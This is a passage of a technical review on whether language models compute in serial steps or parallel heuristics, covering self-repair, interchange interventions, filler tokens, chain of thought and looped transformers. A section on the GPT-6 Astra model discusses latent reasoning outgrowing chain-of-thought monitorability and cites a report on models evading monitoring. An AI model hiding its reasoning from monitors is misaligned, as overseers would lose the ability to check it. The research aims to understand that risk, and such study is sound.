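These results come from one simple task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards. McGrath and colleagues' 70 per cent came from a 7B model, but they removed whole layers and tested factual recall, so the figures don't contradict each other. Gong and colleagues also looked for backups in eight models other than GPT-2, this time for heads that continue repeated sequences. The backups they picked explained the models' response to damage better than random heads in all eight, but beat the simpler choice of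 the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

### Why models repair damage they never meet

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair was caused by *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, so its training rewarded coping with missing parts. But Chinchilla and the Pythia models were trained without dropout and also repair themselves, so dropout might strengthen self-repair but can't be necessary for it. In Patrawala and colleagues' comparison, the two model families whose layers don't correct each other are GPT-2 and Phi, and both designs include dropout. If dropout matters there, it seems to hinder correction.

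McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break components by accident, so that a model benefits from spares during training. They call this conjecture, and they didn't test it. A truly idle spare would also be hard to maintain, because gradient descent has no reason to preserve a head that never affects a prediction. GPT-2's backups don't have this problem, since Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names in ordinary text. (Whether training penalises duplicates is a separate question.)

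Another idea is that a deep network acts like an ensemble of shallower ones. McGrath and colleagues cite work from 2016 that found this in image classifiers whose layers, like a transformer's, add to a shared stream. An ensemble would explain why removing one part does little harm, but not why the remaining parts then change what they do.

Rushing and Nanda's *iterative inference* hypothesis explains that. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft answer, and each layer adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. The first head that can do a job does it, and its output signals to later heads that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job instead. In support, they gave GPT-2's backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began copying names. They also found heads that contribute less when their own output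 is added to their input. But the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that do basic jobs, such as copying information from the previous token.

Some self-repair is an artefact of the ablation. In Pythia-160M, only normalisation can respond to the loss of a last-layer head, yet setting one such head to zero sometimes raised the right answer's logit. Replacing a head's output with its average isn't always safe either. Ahmad and colleagues found that doing this to one of GPT-2's name movers pushed the signal outside its normal range on 40 per cent of prompt pairs. But artefacts of normalisation can't explain the backup heads, which kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed.

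### Three things called redundancy

Researchers use "redundancy" for duplicates that are always active, for backups that act only after damage, and for partial rules that overlap. An invented example shows how they differ. Components A and B support the answer 158 to the subtraction 226 − 68:

| Kind | Intact model | Without A | Without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active duplicates | Each adds 1.5 logits to 158 | 1.5 lost | 3 lost |
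| Backup | A adds 3, B adds nothing | 1 lost, because B now adds 2 | 3 lost |
| Overlapping rules | A adds 1.5 to results from 150 to 180, B adds 1.5 to results ending in 8 | 1.5 lost | 3 lost |

Duplicates and overlapping rules have the same effect on the right answer, so telling them apart requires looking at the wrong answers. If A and B are duplicates, removing either has the same effect. If they are overlapping rules, removing A makes the wrong answer 248 more likely relative to the right one, while removing B makes 155 more likely.

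Only overlapping rules directly support the claim that models compute with many different heuristics side by side. Active duplicates also use width, but they repeat one computation, perhaps to average out noise. Idle backups take up room in the weights but add nothing to the normal computation. GPT-2's backups are in between, since they are partly active and some do a slightly different job. For example, two of them copy both names equally, which makes names more likely than other words but doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John.

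In copy suppression, the suppressing head needs the result of an earlier component, so the two form a short serial chain and aren't redundant. Any repair in which a later component changes its output is also serial, because that component has to react to something an earlier layer did or failed to do. Neurons in the same layer run at the same time and can't repair one another. A large amount of self-repair is therefore poor evidence of wide computation. The arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B are better evidence, because removing a rule did the most damage on the prompts it applied to.

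Researchers also can't tell from a list of backups how much redundancy is left. Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in their circuit, then searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. When they removed the worst set from both, the two margins differed by 3.09 logits, or 87 per cent of the original margin.

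## How to tell a serial algorithm from parallel heuristics

Suppose a model completes "2 + 3 + 4 =" with 9 in one forward pass. It may add 2 and 3 first and then add 4 to the 5. It may also bring all three numbers to the last position and add up cues about the total, without ever forming the 5. The output is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model or at its behaviour on other inputs. The two accounts predict different results on six tests:

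| Test | Serial algorithm | Parallel heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Read off intermediate results layer by layer | The 5 appears before the 9 | The 5 needn't appear, and a rough 9 may come first |
| Replace the 5 with another sum | The answer changes to match | No matching change |
| Hold the 5 fixed and change the 2 | The answer stays the same | The answer changes, because the 2 has other routes to the output |
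| Ablate the rules that fit one prompt | No special damage to that prompt, since all prompts share the same steps | Most damage to prompts that those rules fit |
| Try unfamiliar inputs | Correct as long as each step works | Errors where cues are weak or conflict |
| Add more required steps | Accuracy holds until the chain outgrows the layers | Accuracy depends on which shortcuts training supplied |

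An exact parallel method, such as adding remainders, would match the right-hand column on the first three tests but still handle unfamiliar inputs. The claim that a method is serial therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that it is exact.

### Reading intermediate results

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3.2 3B on 4,401 arithmetic prompts that involve an intermediate calculation. In 64 per cent of the prompts, the intermediate result became the top-ranked token somewhere between layers 16 and 27, which is what a serial algorithm would produce.

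But a probe can also read an intermediate result from a parallel mechanism. If a state holds a and b in two separate directions, a linear probe can add them and output a + b, even though the model never added them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found that this is a real risk. Every token that Merin varied left a trace at the last position of the prompt, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence.

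Merin therefore asks whether a probe reads the sum better than it could from separate copies of the digits. A second check compares addition problems with subtraction problems. If the model computes the value it needs, a + b should be easier to read than a − b in addition problems, and the reverse in subtraction problems, whereas a general mixture of a and b would make both readable in either kind. Ouro-1.4B, a small looped transformer, passed both checks on word problems of the form a + b − c, but the signal was tiny. It could also have come from the finished answer, since adding c back gives a + b.

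A model may compute a value but not use it at the place where a probe finds it. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that contains a given city. From layer 12 on, a simple classifier could identify the country from the state at the last token of the prompt in 92 to 100 per cent of cases. Yet up to layer 20, replacing that whole state with the state from a prompt about another country had no effect on the answer. The same replacement at the city's token changed the answer to the other country's capital in more than 80 per cent of cases.

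A failed probe is also only weak evidence that a model lacks the information. For a digit copied from the question, an ordinary probe at the last token was right only 12 to 27 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 10. But a probe that compared prompts differing only in that digit averaged 79 to 88 per cent in three of the four models, so the digit was present even though the ordinary probe usually missed it.

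### Swapping in another sum

An *interchange intervention* is activation patching with a prediction attached. It runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the base, 2 + 3 + 4, which gives 9.
2. Run the source, 6 + 1 + 5, which gives 12, and record the state that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers, here 7.
3. Run the base again, but insert the recorded state in place of the original one.
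4. Let the later layers finish, and compare the output with the prediction, 7 + 4 = 11.

Neither prompt has the answer 11, so the result is hard to explain as a leftover from one of them. Other contents would give other answers:

| What the inserted state carries | New answer |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Only the first number | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| Only the second number | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
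| The finished answer | 12 |
| Nothing the model uses | 9 |

The remaining alternative is that the state holds 6 and 1 without having added them, which would also lead to 11. To rule this out, a researcher has to remove the copies of the inputs from whatever they swap.

This control can greatly change the result. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B two-step problems such as A = 1 + B with B = 2 + 4, and had it answer directly. Swapping the directions that encode B changed the answer as predicted in 28 to 35 per cent of pairs. After Merin removed the copies of the inputs and the answer, the rate fell to 1 to 3 per cent. The removal also discarded about half or more of B's own signal, but a later design that kept 85 per cent of the signal still reached only 4 per cent.

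### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is the theory behind these swaps, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets it out in general form. The theory describes both the algorithm and the network as systems of variables in which some variables determine others. For the three-number sum, the algorithm is:

P = a + b

O = P + c

A researcher then proposes an *alignment*, a choice of which activations in the network correspond to P. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if swapping P in the algorithm always leads to the same output as swapping the aligned activations in the network. The match is rarely perfect, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

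P seldom has a neuron of its own. *Distributed alignment search* therefore looks for a few directions in the activations and swaps only what lies along them:

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R·h_source − R·h_base)

Each row of R is one direction. The bracketed term is the difference between the two prompts along those directions, and the rest of the base state stays the same. Training adjusts R to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

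Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this search on the 12-layer GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned to add three numbers (a, b and c) from 1 to 10 without errors. They could locate the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, a + b fitted better than a + c or b + c, as expected of a model that reads left to right, but only part of the time.

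The hypothesis that the state holds the total was a perfect fit at every layer, including the early ones where the numbers were still separate. Swapping directions that carry everything the answer depends on turns the base problem into the source problem, so those directions always pass the test. A perfect score may therefore be no evidence of what the model has computed so far.

Middling scores are also hard to interpret, because an average can mix several mechanisms. For example, a network might add a + b first on half of its inputs and b + c first on the other half. Swapping a + b would then work only if both the base and the source belong to the first half, which is true of one pair in four. Accuracy would be about 25 per cent, plus chance matches, even though the network runs a two-step procedure on every input.

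Pîslar and colleagues respond by assigning different algorithms to different inputs. They tested this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. In some comparisons, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs without a failed swap, but combinations of two covered 75 or 88 per cent. Some of this gain may come from selection, because they chose each group of inputs by looking at which swaps had succeeded.

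### Blocking routes and removing rules

A successful swap shows that one route to the answer runs through the intermediate result P, but there may be others. If every route runs through P, changing a while holding P at its old value should not change the answer. If the answer still changes with a, the model also uses a directly.

Merin ran a related test on the two-step problems with A and B. If Qwen2.5-7B computed B early and passed it along, the value would have to go through the five tokens between B's equation and the position that produces the answer. Merin replaced the entire state at all five tokens, after every layer, with states from a problem with a different B. The answer changed to fit the different B in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of pairs. Replacing the number in the original equation changed the answer in about 90 per cent.

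The model still reads the original numbers as late as layer 22 of 28, then produces the answer within a few layers, so it doesn't compute B early and carry only B forward. Those few layers could contain two quick steps or a memorised table of small sums.

Such tests depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In the pairs just described, both problems had the same answer, so the test could not have detected a finished answer moving to the last position. When the answers differed, the replacement produced the partner's answer in 8 per cent of cases. Blocking can also remove something the model needs for another purpose, which is probably why Llama 3 8B failed at word problems in Mamidanna and colleagues' restricted runs.

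Ablating the rules that fit a prompt, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic, tests the heuristic account directly. The test can give a false positive, because an exact parallel algorithm could show the same pattern of damage, or a false negative, because self-repair can hide the importance of the ablated rules.

A failed intervention does not prove that a mechanism is absent. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports two attempts to change how a model carries digits, one by swapping a learned set of directions and the other by copying short stretches of the residual stream. Neither attempt supported a simple account of carrying. The paper warns that the network may still contain the information in a form these interventions missed.

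### Unfamiliar inputs and longer chains

Behaviour can separate an exact rule from rough cues on inputs where they disagree. In Sasaki and colleagues' comparisons of metric lengths, two coarse cues, which numeral is bigger and which unit is bigger, explained 82 per cent of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences. The exact difference between the lengths explained 69 per cent, which on its own could suggest that the model applies the correct rule with some noise. Only the close comparisons clearly favoured the coarse cues.

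Another easy test is to change the order of the premises. Pan and colleagues describe work by Lin and others in which models doing arithmetic without written steps treated operations as if their order didn't matter. This worked on fixed templates, but accuracy collapsed when the premises came in random order.

A model can fail on new inputs even if it doesn't use heuristics. An exact procedure can give a wrong answer because the model misread a number, and a serial one can run out of layers on a longer problem. Success is also inconclusive if the heuristics cover every case the researchers tested.

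How accuracy changes with the number of required steps is also indirect evidence. If each step independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a four-step chain succeeds about 66 per cent of the time. But accuracy would decline similarly if longer questions were rarer in training. A better comparison keeps the number of facts the same and changes only whether they depend on one another, as Greenblatt did with questions about ages and atomic numbers. Pan and colleagues cite studies in which models with fewer than a certain number of layers failed at particular chained tasks. But a parallel algorithm that merges neighbouring steps also needs a minimum depth, so a threshold doesn't imply one layer per step.

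### When many algorithms fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network can pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its possible circuits, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly when run alone. On average, each of these circuits allowed about 536 different readings of its neurons as logic gates.

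They also worked in the reverse direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR. Both passed the interchange test with perfect scores, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of algorithm fits rose from 8 to 3,700.

Language models do much more than compute XOR, which could reduce the number of valid explanations for their behavior. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, but only up to four. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Many of those circuits probably differ only in an unnecessary connection.

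Their own first reply is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. A weaker form of agreement among explanations would be enough for the question of serial depth. If the output depends on an intermediate result in every explanation that survives the tests, the network takes at least two dependent steps, whichever gates it uses.

More damagingly, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment may use any reversible function of the activations, then under fairly mild assumptions *every* algorithm for a task is an abstraction of *every* network that solves it. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can still lead to any output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm. The alignment can then decode the inputs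 from the state, compute the intermediate value itself, and pick a new state that makes the network give the desired answer.

This also happened in practice. The team aligned a simple algorithm for completing a sentence with the right one of two names with Pythia models whose weights were still random. Flexible alignments reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on held-out prompts, although these models couldn't do the task at all. Linear alignments improved roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

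One response is to allow only linear alignments. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, think linear maps can be a sensible choice, but their argument doesn't depend on them. They accept Sutter and colleagues' proof that a network may implement an algorithm in a thin sense. In their view, the algorithm *explains* the network only if it also predicts the network's behavior in new situations. A system that really compares whether two pairs match should still succeed when arrows replace the faces it learned on. The new situations must be of a different kind because the random models passed on new prompts of the same kind.

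*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) shows that linear alignments can mislead too, which makes that requirement more pressing. It describes alignments that join two unrelated parts of a model's state. In an invented example, the state contains two numbers. The first is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and the model doesn't use it to choose a verb. The second makes the model choose a plural verb whenever it is above zero, and it is −0.5 for both of these singular subjects.

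The states are then (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Swapping the two prompts' values along the diagonal between the two directions moves the state for "the man" by (1, 1) to (0, 0.5), and the verb changes from "is" to "are". This makes the model appear to choose verbs by gender, which it never does.

The team found an alignment of this kind in Pythia-1B and another in Llama 3.1 8B. The second was for carrying in two-digit addition, a mechanism that *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, had proposed as plausible. Swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and a slightly extended linear alignment produced such changes. But the direction that separated prompts with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. Removing both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, though the researchers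 acknowledge that self-repair might explain the small drop. They could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

Makelov and colleagues earlier described a similar illusion, in which a swap acts through a pathway that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also extend into directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions doesn't make an explanation false. *Parasite Features* avoids this dispute because its two directions can both be active in normal use, and the fault lies in connecting them.

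### What would justify the claim

No single test is enough to say that a model runs a serial algorithm on a task. A strong case would combine these results:

1. The intermediate result is present before the answer, and copies of the inputs can't account for it.
2. Swapping it produces the predicted new answer, one that neither prompt has. Random directions and copied inputs don't have this effect, and the score holds within groups of similar prompts.
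3. When researchers hold the intermediate result fixed, changing the inputs behind it no longer affects the answer.
4. The alignment keeps working on new kinds of prompts without further training.
5. The later step accepts the same intermediate result from a different task.

Calling the procedure exact would further require correct answers on unfamiliar inputs where rough cues conflict.

Less evidence can still support a narrower claim. A successful probe is enough to say that the information is present, and a controlled swap can show that the model uses it at that point. If the inputs still affect the output when the intermediate result is held fixed, the serial route is one of several. Ablations and error patterns can make one account more likely, but they usually don't rule out an exact parallel algorithm.

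Merin's test with cities and countries comes fairly close to the full standard. Swapping just 24 directions at the city's token, with copies of the city's name removed, made the model answer with the other country's capital in 79 per cent of 1,038 pairs. But each country has one capital, so those directions might already encode the capital instead of the country. Asking for the country's currency after the same swap would help settle this.

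Feucht and colleagues did that sort of transfer by moving intermediate sums from questions about months into plain addition prompts. Their result is good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B adds first and then converts the sum to a month, though it doesn't rule out a shortcut running in parallel.

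## What happens when a model gets more depth or more width

Swaps and ablations can show how a model reaches an answer, but not whether it would do better with more layers. A more direct test is to give a model extra depth, or extra width instead, and see what changes. There are three ways to do this:

| Change | Width | Longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | More positions to compute in | Almost the same |
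| Chain of thought | More positions to compute in | Longer, because each written token feeds a new pass |
| Looping | The same positions | Longer, because the same layers run several times |

Filler tokens are tokens without content, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. The model runs all its layers at every dot, but results from later layers still can't return to earlier ones. A serial computation passed along 300 dots therefore has to fit into the same number of layers as one without dots.

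### More positions, same layers

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced models' chains of thought with dots and found no benefit. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) recount in *Reading Between the Dots* that small transformers later learned to use such filler, but only with special training on steps that could run in parallel.

Recent large models benefit without such training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question that chained facts:

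| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |

Gemini's reasoning may not have been fully suppressed, but that doubt doesn't apply to Opus 4. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. One harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly (76 + 6 = 82, lead) 20 per cent of the time without filler and 80 per cent with it.

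Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in two large open models, whose activations they could examine:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give the last letter of a name the model must recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

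Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet were about equally effective as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help at all. Positions there can't attend to the question, so the gain must depend on computing something about it, not just on a longer prompt. But a Qwen 3 model with 480 billion parameters improved by only 4 points on the letter task and not at all on addition.

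### What the model computes at the dots

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to read the activations at the filler dots. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first was readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model was wrong, both facts were usually still readable but the sum wasn't, so the model seems to have recalled the facts but failed to add them.

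The equations show the order of the steps more clearly. Each problem requires the model to work out a chain of values in turn. Without filler, these values appeared at the answer position one after another, from earlier to later layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The computation over the dots therefore looks more like an ordinary forward pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task.

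They also tested whether the model uses what the dots contain. They replaced everything that later positions can read from the dots in one run with the contents from another run. For example, the first run might add 93 to Mozart's age at death, which gives 128, and the other might add 93 to Galileo's, which gives 170. On 500 such pairs, with 100 dots, the other run's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time.

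Both prompts add 93, so the result would be 170 whether the dots contain Galileo's age, the finished sum or a copy of his name. The test therefore can't show what the dots pass on. Sums of two facts give more specific evidence. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first fact was often readable had 93 per cent of the effect of replacing all the dots, while replacing the other 41 positions did little. The low rate of complete swaps also suggests that the answer position can get information from the question without using the dots.

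### What a gain from width alone implies

Filler adds almost no depth, so if a model gets a question wrong without filler but reliably right with it, the computation must fit into the model's layers. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on chained equations nearly doubled with filler, although that task looks like one that would benefit from extra depth.

Extra layers might have fixed the same failures, because a narrow network can sometimes do in sequence what a wider network does in parallel. A gain from width therefore doesn't prove that the model had enough depth. But it does mean that a model's failure to answer immediately is weak evidence that it has too few layers, unless someone has also tested it with filler tokens.

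Width seems to be scarce even when the steps don't depend on each other. Greenblatt asked models to add the answers to several separate factual questions, so they could look up the answers in parallel. They did better than on chains with the same number of facts, but by less than he had expected. Filler helped substantially. Perhaps recalling many facts at one position causes interference, and extra positions let the model keep the facts apart. The extra positions could also give it several attempts at the same lookup.

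Even with filler, Greenblatt's models couldn't handle four hops. Brauer and colleagues found that gains levelled off as they added filler, and that very long stretches reduced accuracy. The gains also aren't evidence for heuristics over serial algorithms, because filler can help a model with either kind of computation.

### Adding depth through written steps

A chain of thought lets early layers use late results, so it increases serial depth with every token. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured the effect on three models from 2024. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

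| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition maths) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The gains were large in mathematics and small on knowledge questions. Within benchmarks, accuracy without a chain of thought fell as problems required more sequential steps, while accuracy with one stayed about the same. We would expect this pattern if depth were the bottleneck.

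But written steps also add positions, and they let a model imitate the worked solutions in its training text. Lanham and colleagues controlled for the extra positions by replacing the written steps with dots. The dots gave no benefit in the older models they tested, so the gain from written steps must have come from their content. In newer models that can use filler such as dots, part of the gain may come from the width that extra positions add.

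A hard limit on depth is also unlikely, because GSM8K problems need two to eight steps and the shallowest of the three models has 28 layers. The theorem that motivated Kurtulush's study guarantees failure only for prompts whose token count has more than 10³⁴ digits. The models can't solve most of these maths problems directly with the weights they learned, but a model with the same layers and different weights might.

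The programming results are harder to interpret because models without a chain of thought could still write up to 256 tokens of code, and each line can serve as an intermediate step for the next.

### Running the same layers again

Looping adds depth without adding weights or written steps. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two initial layers, a core of four layers that runs r times, and two final layers:

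e = initial layers(input)

sᵢ = core(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

output = final layers(sᵣ)

The core receives the encoded input e and its own previous state s on every loop. Without e, the result could depend too much on the starting state, which is random. With 32 loops, the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence, using only eight distinct layers. The team randomly varied the number of loops during training so that the model could work with different amounts of computation.

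The benefit of looping depended on the task. According to Raschka, scores on the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag levelled off after about eight loops, while school maths and programming benefited from more. He also describes a 2025 study in which looping hardly changed how much information a model of fixed size could memorise but improved its multi-step mathematics. This fits the experiments on chained facts, where running the same layers twice let a network use one stored copy of a fact for either hop.

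Part of the improvement with more loops is weak evidence about the task, because a model that usually trains with many loops may not have a usable answer after only a few. Cutting its loops can therefore hurt its performance whatever the task. Comparing separately trained models avoids this problem. Raschka describes one such comparison, *SMELT* (2026), which ran the middle half of a model's layers twice and made the model narrower to offset the extra computation. Other parts were adjusted to keep the total number of parameters about equal. *SMELT* estimated that the looped design needed 6.8 to 18 per cent less training compute to reach the same loss, so trading some width for depth gave a modest gain at the sizes tested.

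### How many loops work

Models differ greatly in how they divide their depth between distinct layers and loops:

| Model | Layers in the loop | Loops | Layers applied in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model | 4 | 32 on average in training | 132 |

The number of loops alone is a poor measure of depth, because Ouro runs only four loops but applies more layers than the model with 32 loops. Nanbeige's developers chose two loops because adding more brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable.

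*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from September 2026, includes a survey of loop counts in other models. An AI model wrote the survey, and the post's author had not read most of the papers, so the figures are provisional. One paper reportedly found that plain looped transformers got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version trained with up to 12. The largest looped model in the survey, with 20 billion parameters, used two loops.

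### Whether a loop learns a reusable procedure

Looped layers might learn one step of an algorithm that keeps working when repeated more times, or they might learn weights that give a good answer only at the loop count used in training. Geiping and colleagues' model still works with 64 loops, twice its training average, but training occasionally used counts that high.

In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this more strictly. Their networks had to decide which points in a graph are connected, directly or through other points. They trained one network with three loops on paths of four points, froze its weights and tested it on paths of 16 points. It solved these perfectly with six loops but failed with fewer or more.

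Their theory explains why. Let P be a matrix that mixes each point's information with that of its neighbours, and let E be a matrix that treats all points alike. After t loops, the network's state is:

Hₜ = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) · (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

Each loop triples the number of mixing steps, so this is a parallel method that covers long distances with few loops. If γ is 1, the network computes only the mixing. But three loops don't finish the mixing even on the training graphs, and training reduces the resulting error by making γ slightly smaller than 1. This small bias grows with every further loop. With an invented γ of 0.999, it leaves:

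| Loops | Mixing steps | Share of the graph signal left by the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 99% |
| 6 | 729 | 69% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 4% |

The network misses connections when it runs too few loops for information to spread far enough. If it runs too many, the signal that separates the groups fades and the network predicts connections that don't exist. Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range of loop counts that work.

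The network learned a procedure it could reuse on harder problems, but only within limits. This is a favourable case, because the task repeats a single operation and the simplified network has no MLP. A language model may need different operations at each step, and Yang and colleagues' result doesn't show that a looped language model would learn to reuse them.

### GPT-6 Astra and the growth of unwritten reasoning

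Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reported that OpenAI uses looping in part of GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use. Raschka thinks this rumour is very probably true. OpenAI's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's doesn't settle whether Astra uses looping, because a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also fit that description.

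*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra runs three or four loops, and quotes Greenblatt's point that the statement would still be true if OpenAI could easily raise the number of loops later. Whether more loops would help depends on how OpenAI trained the model, as the graph experiments illustrate.

Astra can nevertheless do much more without written steps than earlier models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes a description of the range of tasks it can complete this way as "greatly expanded". According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve maths problems without written working that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve problems that take those students about 6 minutes.

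If Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, a huge increase in layers or loops can't explain this progress, though a smaller one may have contributed. Better pretraining is another likely cause. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base models predict text more accurately (have lower perplexity). Some architecture changes also helped.

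Better pretraining could help a model store facts in layers where it can use them for a second hop, or complete each step in fewer layers. It might also simply teach the model more shortcuts. Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. Reading the intermediate values, as Brauer and colleagues did, would help, but outside researchers don't have access to Astra's activations.

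## Priors over programs and circuits: length, speed, size and depth

The four circuits for the parity of eight bits give the same answer on every string, so training data alone can't favour one over another. Which one a learner finds depends on what else it favours. Theorists describe this with a *prior*, the weight that a learner assigns to each candidate solution before it sees any data. Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by how well the candidate predicts the data:

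P(candidate | data) ∝ P(data | candidate) × P(candidate)

If two candidates predict the data equally well, the data never change the ratio of their weights.

The priors describe idealised learners, and nobody writes their formulas into a language model. Only experiments can show which of these learners real training resembles.

### Program length

In 1964, Solomonoff proposed weighting programs by their length. If |p| is the length of program p in bits, his prior for a string of data x is:

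M(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output starts with x

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes M(x) as the probability that a universal computer prints a string starting with x when fair coin flips supply its program. The chance of getting a particular 20-bit program this way is about one in a million, and each additional bit halves it.

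The formula doesn't include running time, so a program that runs for billions of years counts as much as one of the same length that finishes instantly. No algorithm can compute M, because none can determine which unfinished programs will eventually print x.

Length also depends on the programming language. Fortnow notes in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity* that using a different universal computer changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. This constant hardly matters for a gigabyte of data, but it can be larger than every difference in length between four ways of computing parity.

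### Length plus time

Levin's *Kt complexity* adds a charge for time:

Kt(x) = the smallest |p| + log₂ t over all programs p that print x in t steps

In this formula, doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit to the program. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026; first published in 1984) uses natural logarithms, which only changes the units.

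The logarithm comes from a method of searching for programs. The method runs all programs side by side and gives each program p a share 2^(−|p|) of the computing time. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, so if it needs 1,000 steps, it finishes after about a million steps of the whole search. In general, a program that needs t steps finishes after t × 2^|p| steps, and the logarithm of that number is |p| + log₂ t. Kt therefore measures, on a logarithmic scale, how long such a search takes to find x. Levin shows that trying answers in order of Kt solves any search problem as fast as the best possible algorithm, up to a constant factor, though Fortnow calls such constants "horrendously large".

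In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) motivates his *speed prior* by assuming that a machine with limited resources generated the data. Strings that take a long time to compute should then be rare. He requires that all the strings no program can compute within t steps have a total probability at most proportional to 1/t.

Filan and colleagues compare his prior with one that they built directly from Kt. Up to a constant factor, the two are:

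Schmidhuber's speed prior = sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t

Kt-based speed prior = sum of 2^(−|p|) / t

Schmidhuber's original speed prior thus counts length twice, and it puts more emphasis on length, relative to time, than the Kt-based variant does. To keep the same weight, a program that is one bit longer has to be four times as fast under Schmidhuber's prior, but only twice as fast under the variant.

### Gates and depth

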